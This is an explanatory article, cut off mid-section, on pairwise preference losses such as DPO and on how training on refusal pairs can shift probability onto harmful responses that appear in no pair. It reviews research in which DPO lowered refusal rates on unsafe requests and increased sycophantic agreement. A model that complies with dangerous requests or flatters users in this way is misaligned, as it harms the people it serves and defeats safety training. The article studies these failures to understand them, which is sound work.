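# Pairwise preference losses and the harmful outputs they leave unpenalised

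## What is a pairwise preference loss?

A pairwise preference loss is the number that developers try to lower when they train a language model on pairs of responses. They take two responses to the same prompt, label one as better, and adjust the model to favour it. The loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. Developers use this method to make models more helpful and safer, for instance by labelling a refusal as better than an answer that would help someone commit a crime. However, a dangerous request has many possible harmful answers, and a pair can include only one or two of them.

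### The probability of a response

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The product gets very small for long responses. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token response has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

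Given a prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Researchers call the model the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. These probabilities sum to one across all responses to a prompt, so lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others. Mistral's models in *Ministral 3* (2026) have a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^500 different responses of a hundred tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many readable ones to list.

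After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. *WildTrace* (2026) describes this as raising the probability of each token of the target response given the tokens before it. As an example of the limits of imitation, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. Unlike a demonstration, a preference pair also includes a response for the model to move away from.

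### Where the pairs come from

In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample two responses to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model, and a person picks the better one. Each record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Suppose the prompt asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door. The preferred response might decline and suggest calling the neighbour, while the rejected one might explain how to pick the lock.

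The labeller need not be a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as sources of labels. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to rank them. Four continuations make six pairs, so this gave 150,000 pairs labelled without human judgement.

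The usual argument for collecting pairs is that people compare two answers more reliably than they grade one. Two raters may give the same answer 7 and 5 out of 10, yet both prefer it to the alternative. Rafailov and colleagues claim, more modestly, that relative judgements are often easier to collect than demonstrations written by experts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons are also mathematically convenient, because they fit naturally into existing probabilistic models of choice and require no absolute scores. It also warns that annotators work under time pressure, disagree with one another, and sometimes reward a confident answer that is wrong. A comparison also records only which response the annotator preferred, not by how much or whether either response was acceptable.

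### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into something a network can learn from, most methods use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have since used to rank sports teams. Each competitor a has a hidden score r(a), and the chance that a beats b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

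The logistic function σ, or sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If response a has a score of 2 and response b has a score of 1, the difference is 1 and a is preferred with probability σ(1) ≈ 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the difference.

Training runs the formula backwards. The labels are known, and the network has to find scores that make them likely. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label:

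loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset by widening the score differences that agree with the labels and reversing those that do not.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the formula's assumptions about people: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator judges it with a personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. The paper also notes that the Bradley-Terry model has far less data per item here than in its original use. In a public arena where chatbots compete for users' votes, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model on average.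 In preference training, a given response typically appears in a single comparison, which is too little to estimate a separate score for each response. A neural network instead computes the score from features that many responses share, and a label on one response can change the score of another only through those features.

### First use: a reward model for reinforcement learning

The older use of this loss is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its input is a prompt and a response, its output is the score r, and its training loss is the one above. Then they use the reward model to train the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.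 The aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over responses that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Without such a price, the policy could drift into regions where the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

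The reward model scores whatever the policy generates, so this method can in principle penalise responses that appear in no pair. How well it does so depends on how well the reward model's scores generalise beyond the responses in its training pairs.

### Second use: direct preference optimization

RLHF is expensive and often unstable. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says many groups were struggling to reproduce it with open models in May 2023. That month, Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

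The derivation starts from the objective above. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is the best because dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising KL(π ‖ π_best) − log Z(x) for each prompt. The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is at π = π_best.

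On its own the formula is of little practical use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is identical for both responses, so it disappears in the subtraction. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of π_best gives the DPO loss:

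loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The expression inside σ is β times the margin. The margin is how much more the preferred response's log-probability has risen than the rejected one's, relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18, and after some training the policy gives them −19 and −21. The preferred response has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the margin is 4. With β at 0.1, the default in the original experiments, the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.51, down from 0.69 at the start, when the policy and reference model were identical.

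DPO takes little compute because Z(x) cancels. The cancellation also removes from the loss the only term that sums over responses outside the pair.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in the DPO form that leads to the same best policy, so this rewriting loses no generality. The result concerns the ideal endpoint of training. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined the training process and found that such losses generally hold a policy near the reference model in a different way from the KL penalty in RLHF. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, whereas DPO measures departures from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset.

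Several related methods keep the comparison but change the function applied to it. Tang and colleagues write three of them in terms of the same margin, here m. DPO uses log(1 + exp(−βm)), which is the loss above in another form and keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin grows. IPO uses (βm − 1)², which penalises a margin above the target as much as one that falls short by the same amount. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − βm), which is zero once βm reaches 1, and its original version adds a supervised term. SimPO drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token so that length matters less, and requires the preferred response to lead by a set amount. Apart from SLiC's supervised term, each of these losses takes its inputs only from the two responses in the pair.

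### Pairwise losses in current models

Recent model reports show that developers still use pairwise losses, mostly as one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the reasoning models, the team built pairs from 200,000 prompts without human labels, taking the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' responses improved it. Reinforcement learning then brought larger gains than it did straight after supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, reused the Olmo 3 pairs for a model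 trained on AMD hardware, again between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

About 12,000 of the 200,000 Olmo 3 prompts concern safety. For these too, each pair records which model wrote which response. A safety label would instead mark a single response as harmful or not. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose only from 64.8 to 65.3 in the DPO stage. The team built the pairs to improve reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what DPO can do for safety, but it shows that a pairwise stage can work well by its own standard and leave safety almost unchanged.

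Other developers use pairwise comparisons elsewhere in training. Mistral's team trained its reasoning models with DPO as the last step, after reinforcement learning, using pairs freshly sampled from the model being trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a Bradley-Terry reward model for reinforcement learning and calls its scores "unbounded and noisy", since a higher score does not always go with a better response. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing scalar reward models with a model that judges responses against written rubrics.

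Training on pairs affects outputs that no pair contains, sometimes for the worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sided with users to please them. The rate more than doubled in the DPO stage, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the rise.

The direction of such side effects matters a great deal for safety. In the example of the neighbour's door, the pair holds one refusal and one explanation of lock-picking. The model could also explain how to drill out the cylinder or force a window, or describe the same lock-picking method in other words or another language. None of these responses appears in the loss. What happens to their probability when the model trains on the pair?

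## Which outputs does the loss push down, and which does it leave alone?

DPO acts directly on the two responses in a pair. It affects every other response to the prompt indirectly, because all the probabilities must sum to one and the network computes them with the same parameters. The two indirect effects are easiest to consider separately, starting with an imaginary model in which responses share no parameters.

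### The gradient of the DPO loss

Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The DPO loss is −log σ(βm), where m is the margin. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out when one takes the derivative, leaving

gradient = −β · σ(−βm) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to all the parameters. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, in the direction that widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. The factor σ(−βm) sets how hard the pair pushes. It is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues included this weight for a reason: when they tried a version without it, the language model could degenerate.

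Now suppose that each response has its own logit, an unnormalised score s(y) that the model can adjust freely. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

π(y | x) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all responses, so it is the same for both members of the pair and cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)

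The loss depends on only two logits, those of the preferred and rejected responses. Each training step raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves all the others unchanged. The other responses' probabilities still change, because the softmax denominator changes. The same is true of any loss that depends on the policy only through the margin, such as IPO, or SLiC without its supervised term.

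### An example with four responses

Suppose a policy can respond to a dangerous prompt in only four ways: a refusal, two harmful answers A and B, and a harmless answer that is not a refusal. The training data contain one pair, in which the refusal is preferred to A, so B is an unpaired harmful output. The table gives the four probabilities at the start and after training has raised the refusal's logit and lowered A's, first by 1 each and then by 3 each.

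| Response | Start | After +1 and −1 | After +3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Harmful A | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Harmful B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Harmless other | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

In the middle column, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31 (with β at 0.5), even though B has become more likely. The policy is still safer overall, since the combined probability of A and B has fallen from 0.80 to 0.57. But B now makes up over 60% of the harmful probability, up from 38%.

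B rises because A starts out five times as likely as the refusal, so equal and opposite changes to their logits take more probability from A than they add to the refusal. The surplus goes to the responses outside the pair, including B. B peaks at about 0.35, when the refusal and A are equally likely. It returns to 0.30 when the two have swapped their starting probabilities, then keeps falling. If the refusal had started out more likely than A, B would have fallen from the first step. The temporary rise therefore occurs on prompts where the policy starts out more likely to comply than refuse, which are the prompts that most need safety training.

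B is also three times as likely as the harmless answer in every column. The loss does not distinguish between the two, so their probabilities fall by the same proportion as the refusal becomes more likely.

With enough training, B's probability in this example would fall towards zero, but slowly, because the weight shrinks as the margin grows. In the last column the margin is 6 and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05, while B still has a probability of 0.12. At a constant step size, bringing B down to 0.01 would take more than twelve times as many further updates as the run had taken to reach that point. IPO and SLiC would stop much earlier, because both reach their minimum when βm equals 1. At this β, that is the middle column, where B is above its starting probability.

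The weight also depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on which response the policy now favours. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examined the case where the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability 10 lower than A's. Once the margin has reached 8, the weight at β = 0.5 is below 0.02, yet A is still about seven times as likely as the refusal. The gradient still shifts the policy towards the refusal, but slowly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also end with a policy that favours the rejected response, if the KL penalty outweighs the difference in reward.

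### A fixed gap at any level

The loss determines the gap between the two log-probabilities in a pair but not their level, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. For instance, a policy that gives the refusal 0.64 and A 0.20 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.032 and 0.01, because the ratio is 3.2 in both cases. The first policy leaves 0.16 for all other responses and the second leaves 0.958, and the loss would be no higher if B had nearly all of that 0.958.

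*C2-DPO* (2025) plots the probabilities of the two responses in a preference pair against each other. The optimal solutions form a line that includes points where both probabilities fall almost to zero.

Guo and colleagues, who propose a loss that removes this freedom, also explain why the level tends to drift downwards. After fine-tuning, sensible responses have far higher log-probabilities than meaningless text. Further training tends to lower these high values through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new. Once the gap between the two responses is wide, the gradient is too weak to raise them again.

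*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treats preference training as a regression on a large table, with one row per comparison and one column per possible prompt-response pair. Each row has nonzero entries only in the columns of the two responses compared. Even a large dataset has far fewer rows than a single prompt has possible responses, so almost every column contains only zeros, and the loss does not directly constrain the corresponding responses. The paper calls the objective "heavily under-constrained". In its small-scale experiments, training moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the preference data.

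### When the Bradley-Terry fit is not unique

*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the DPO loss cannot have a unique minimiser if some response is never compared with any other. Statisticians knew a version of this problem long before language models.

Suppose a policy minimises the loss and some response appears in no comparison. Halving the probability of every other response and moving the freed probability to the uncompared one keeps the total at one. It also preserves the ratios between compared responses, so the loss does not change. The new policy is therefore also a minimiser, although it assigns at least half of its probability to a response that nobody has judged.

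Part of the case for DPO is the original derivation, which shows that the ideal RLHF policy minimises the DPO loss. But if the loss has many minimisers, reaching one of them doesn't guarantee that training has found the ideal policy. As a remedy, Hong and colleagues propose a different preference model and a training method that contrasts each preferred response with many negatives.

Ford showed in 1957 that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are unique, apart from a constant added to all of them, if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Each response in the chain must have beaten the next at least once. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) show that, under this condition, DPO has a single optimum over the compared responses. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset of human preferences,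 1,320 of 1,399 sets of comparisons meet the condition.

The example with four responses fails the condition in two ways. No arrow touches B or the harmless answer, and no arrow runs back from A to the refusal, because A never wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* deals with such one-sided data, where the best-fitting chance of winning can be exactly 0 or 1, which no finite scores can produce. In DPO, the loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum.

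More annotators would solve only the second problem. Suppose five people judge the pair and four prefer the refusal. The best fit now gives the refusal an 80% chance of winning. With β at 0.5, the policy should therefore make the refusal 3.2 times as likely as A. Both policies from the previous subsection meet that target exactly, the one that leaves 0.16 for other responses and the one that leaves 0.958. If each response has its own logit and training starts from the reference model, training ends with probabilities of 0.43 for the refusal, 0.14 for A and 0.32 for B. The loss allows many other solutions, and training reaches this one because of the starting point and the structure of the model.

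The condition would apply to B only if someone included B in a comparison. Linking n responses in this way takes at least n comparisons, so no dataset can cover every harmful answer to a prompt.

Hong and colleagues also looked for the problem in a trained model. They took responses written for other prompts, which almost nobody would prefer, and measured their DPO reward (β times the change in log-probability since the start of training). With a correct fit, these mismatched responses would have had much lower rewards than the rejected ones, but they did not. This shows that DPO had not recovered the true reward, but it is weaker evidence of danger, because a mismatched response starts with a tiny probability and remains unlikely even if its reward is too high.

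### Responses that share parameters

No language model stores a separate logit for each response. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, point out that a model of that kind could not generalise at all, since a high score for one response would have no effect on a nearly identical one. In a real network, a small training step changes the log-probability of any response z by approximately

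η · β · σ(−βm) · ∇ log π(z | x) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

where η is the step size and the product of the two lists of derivatives is an inner product, a measure of how far they point the same way. So z becomes less likely if its gradient overlaps more with the rejected response's than with the preferred one's. Consider the neighbour's door again. A second explanation of lock-picking, in different words, probably relies on much the same parameters as the rejected explanation. Training would then push both down, although only one of them appears in the data.

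The main reply to the criticism of pairwise losses is that the calculation with separate logits describes a model that cannot generalise, whereas networks are trained on examples so that they will generalise. The formula also suggests that, in a good pair, the rejected response has a lot in common with other harmful answers and the preferred response has little in common with them.

However, B can also share parameters with the refusal. The table shows the final probabilities when we add one shared parameter to the four-response example and training moves every affected parameter by 1.

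| What B shares | Refusal | Harmful A | Harmful B | Harmless other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| A parameter with A | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A parameter with the refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

B started at 0.30. It falls in one row and rises in the other two, although the pair is the same and the loss improves in all three. The last row is realistic for models that write one token at a time, because two responses with the same opening share the token probabilities for that opening. If training makes "I can't recommend this" more likely as a first sentence, it also tends to raise the probability of a response that continues with "but here is how people do it".

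Shared parameters can even lower the preferred response's probability. With separate logits, the refusal's logit rises relative to every other response's at each step, so its probability can only rise. Bareilles and colleagues prove a similar general result for separate scores under a family of Bradley-Terry models. For networks with shared parameters, they prove only that, under mild conditions, adding a comparison with a small weight widens the gap between the two scores. Either score may still move in the wrong direction. They also trained six Llama models of one to eight billion parameters and recorded the scores before and after each step. The scores of both the preferred and rejected responses sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response's probability falls while the loss improves, requires shared parameters.

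*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes an extreme case in which the model ignores word order and has one adjustable score for each token. Suppose the preferred response is "I cannot help" and the rejected one is "I can help". The responses differ in only one word, so DPO raises the score of "cannot" and lowers the score of "can". If training goes on long enough, the probability moves to "cannot cannot cannot", and the preferred response becomes very unlikely. A transformer conditions each token on the ones before it, so it need not fail this crudely, but the case is still proof that shared parameters do not guarantee sensible generalisation.

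Defending DPO by pointing to shared parameters raises a further difficulty. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) observes that DPO's design assumes a policy class containing every possible assignment of probabilities to responses. The model with separate logits meets this assumption, but a real network does not, and statisticians have found that estimates from models with this kind of mismatch can be arbitrary and sensitive to which data are collected. The features that let a network generalise from A to B therefore also weaken the proof that DPO finds the right policy. Holliday and colleagues acknowledge that their own work deliberately leaves out the links in meaning through which a comparison of two responses can change a third.

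We cannot tell from theory alone whether B will become less likely, because that depends on which features the network uses to represent the refusal, A and B. We have to measure the outcome in trained models.

### The dispute over unseen outputs

Researchers also disagree about whether DPO actively favours responses that its data do not cover. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a trained reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

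The proof of the second part uses three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the data contain one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss is as low as possible whenever the second response has probability zero. A policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, even though the third response never appears in the data. PPO cannot produce that policy, because the best RLHF policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, which leaves the third response at zero.

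Xu and colleagues then tested the idea on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt had one correct response and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. They trained small neural networks with DPO and PPO. DPO made several uncovered responses more likely than under the reference model, and raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also wrongly gave some uncovered responses high scores, but PPO still learned the correct policy. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, because it also applies to the responses that PPO generates outside the dataset.

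Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, reply that the example with three responses is wrong about how DPO behaves. In their analysis, one round of training changes a response's probability by

Δπ(y) = γ · π(y) · [w(y) − Σ w(y′) π(y′)]

where γ is a positive constant and w(y) is the net push that the comparisons give to y, which is zero for an unseen response. The change is proportional to the current probability. A response that starts at exactly zero therefore stays at zero, and DPO can never reach the policy that gives the third response 0.9.

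Xu and colleagues are right about which policies minimise the loss, and Ma and colleagues are right about the path that training takes from the reference model. Training does not end at a random minimiser, so the existence of a bad one does not prove that DPO will reach it.

But the reply covers very little in practice. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax gives every token at every step, and therefore every response, a positive probability (apart from numerical rounding). The theorem's condition therefore never holds for the outputs that matter. For an unseen response with a positive probability, the same formula supports the critics. In the first step of the four-response example, the refusal has a push of +w and A has −w, so B changes by γ · 0.30 · w · (0.50 − 0.10). This is positive, so B rises, as the earlier calculation found.

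A weaker version of the reply holds. When each response has its own logit, the probabilities of all unpaired responses grow by the same factor, which never exceeds 1.18 in the four-response example. A harmful answer that starts at one in a million would still be about one in a million at its peak. Under this assumption, DPO can leave a common harmful output in place or make it somewhat more common, but it cannot make a very rare one the usual answer.

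That conclusion depends on Ma and colleagues' assumption that responses barely interact because the gradients of their logits are almost perpendicular. They justify this partly by noting that random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are. But the gradients for two answers to the same prompt are not random directions, especially if the answers describe the same method or begin with the same sentence. And if the assumption were true, pushing down A would barely affect a paraphrase of A. A defender of DPO can argue that rare outputs stay rare because responses hardly affect one another, or that B falls with A because they affect one another a great deal, but cannot argue both about the same pair of responses.

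Ma and colleagues also ran their own toy problem, with 20 prompts and 20 responses, and left some prompt-response combinations out of training. They saw no apparent problem with the omitted responses. The average reward under ordinary DPO was 4.28 with nothing omitted, 3.98 with 20% omitted and 4.71 with 40%. They suspect that the earlier result came from an artificial feature of the problem with eight responses, where all the incorrect answers were equally bad. In their problem, answers got gradually worse with distance from the correct one. This is a fair reason not to generalise from the rise from 0.11 to 0.23. However, neither experiment involves text, so neither shows how a language model applies what it learns about one harmful answer to another.

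Ma and colleagues also conclude that PPO's advantage may come less from the loss on the pairs than from the pull towards the reference model. This pull keeps each response near its original probability, which helps if the response was rare to begin with. It gives no protection against B, which began at 0.30. To lower B's probability, the reward model would have to give B a low score, and it would have to learn that score from the same pairs.

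## Where does the lost probability go in trained models?

The toy problems don't show what happens when a language model trains on real text. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known answer. Several groups had already observed the preferred response losing probability during training. Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement and investigated which responses gain probability instead. They call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They found both kinds, and catastrophic displacement made two models comply with dangerous requests they had previously refused.

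### One prompt, one token

Razin and colleagues began with a simple case, a single prompt with two one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement about whether the end justifies the means, and the model had to say whether it would make that statement. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt. They did this for ten prompts per pair of tokens and discarded any run in which the loss rose, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

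| Model | Preferred / rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens of a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

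The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the preferred and dispreferred tokens were opposites, the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When they were similar in meaning, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 within five steps, and this happened in all eight runs the researchers kept.

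However, each figure in the table is the largest fall between any two steps of a run, not necessarily the first and last. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains in OLMo-1B, and almost all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front. In Gemma-2B (with "No" over "Never") and Llama-3-8B (with "Sure" over "Yes"), the preferred token finished more than 0.8 above its starting probability, and each token with a different meaning was among the top gainers in only one or two runs. The catastrophic shift was therefore brief, and only OLMo-1B showed it consistently.

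A brief shift can still matter, because a normal training run passes over each pair only a few times. The experiment also rules out some earlier explanations. Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, or the supervised stage before DPO, but it occurred in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on a single example, and in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

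### Training on refusals lowers the refusal rate

The second experiment used SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues dropped 15 of them, trained on 85% of the rest and kept the remainder for testing. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. When both responses were the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one, although picking at random gave similar results.

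After one pass over the data, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on the test requests. The common trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these results, since the data contained no pair in which an answer was preferred to a refusal.

This happened because both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Such a pair trains the model to favour one refusal over another. Answers that comply with the request are not in the pair, so they are unpaired harmful outputs, and they gained the probability that the refusals lost. After training, the models complied with some requests for which they had originally produced two refusals.

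To check this explanation, the researchers trained the models only on pairs of refusals, and the refusal rate fell as it had with the full data. It also fell when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals.

The training set had about 370 pairs, split into batches of 32, so about a dozen updates did this damage. The team had chosen the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, and a lower one might have done less harm. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always has this effect. They point out that developers have used it successfully on general instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

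### Why similar responses cause displacement

To compute the probability of the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, the unembedding W(z). The token's logit is the inner product W(z) · h.

Razin and colleagues simplify the network by letting training adjust h and W directly. For a pair of one-token responses, a DPO step then moves h in the direction

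W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)

This movement changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

W(z) · [W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)]

A token therefore gains probability if its vector points in the direction from the rejected token's vector to the preferred token's, even if it doesn't resemble the preferred token.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for plainness. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, −1) and "Yes" (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2). Most of the disagreement the two words share cancels out, leaving mainly plainness. The inner product with this direction is 4 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −5 for "Never". If the probabilities start at 0.60 for "No", 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "Never", a step of size 0.1 changes them to 0.54, 0.40 and 0.05. The loss has fallen because "No" is now about ten times as likely as "Never", up from six times, even though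 "No" has become less likely and "Yes" more likely.

The example leaves out that training also changes the token vectors, which directly raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected one's. Displacement occurs when the movement of h outweighs this direct effect.

For all six pairs in the table, the direction of movement in the real models had a larger component at right angles to the preferred token's vector than along it. The difference was greatest for "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, where the component at right angles was 3.14 and the component along the vector was 0.16. The theory covers only the change at a given moment, so it explains how the probability of "Yes" can rise but does not trace its later fall.

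Pairs for other prompts can also affect where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues show, for one-token responses, that training on a pair for one prompt tends to make that pair's preferred token more likely on other prompts with similar hidden embeddings. In the models they examined, the embeddings of different prompts nearly always overlapped. By this reasoning, training a model to prefer "Sure" on a harmless request could make "Sure" more likely on a dangerous one.

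### Predicting displacement with the CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these embeddings over the preferred response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The first term measures how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred response's. The second measures how much the training signal from the preferred response raises that response's own probability. A higher score should therefore mean more displacement.

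The exact formula behind the CHES score multiplies each pair of token positions by a separate coefficient. The researchers set all of these coefficients to 1 because, on average, over 69% of them were positive. To test the score despite this rough simplification, they ranked the preference pairs in two general datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by CHES. They then took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

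Computing CHES takes only one pass of the model over each dataset, with no training. However, the score partly depends on response length. Hidden embeddings of different responses almost always have positive inner products (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. To filter data, Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version, which replaces the two sums with averages over the tokens.

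### What prevented the fall in refusals

Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with three changes, one at a time.

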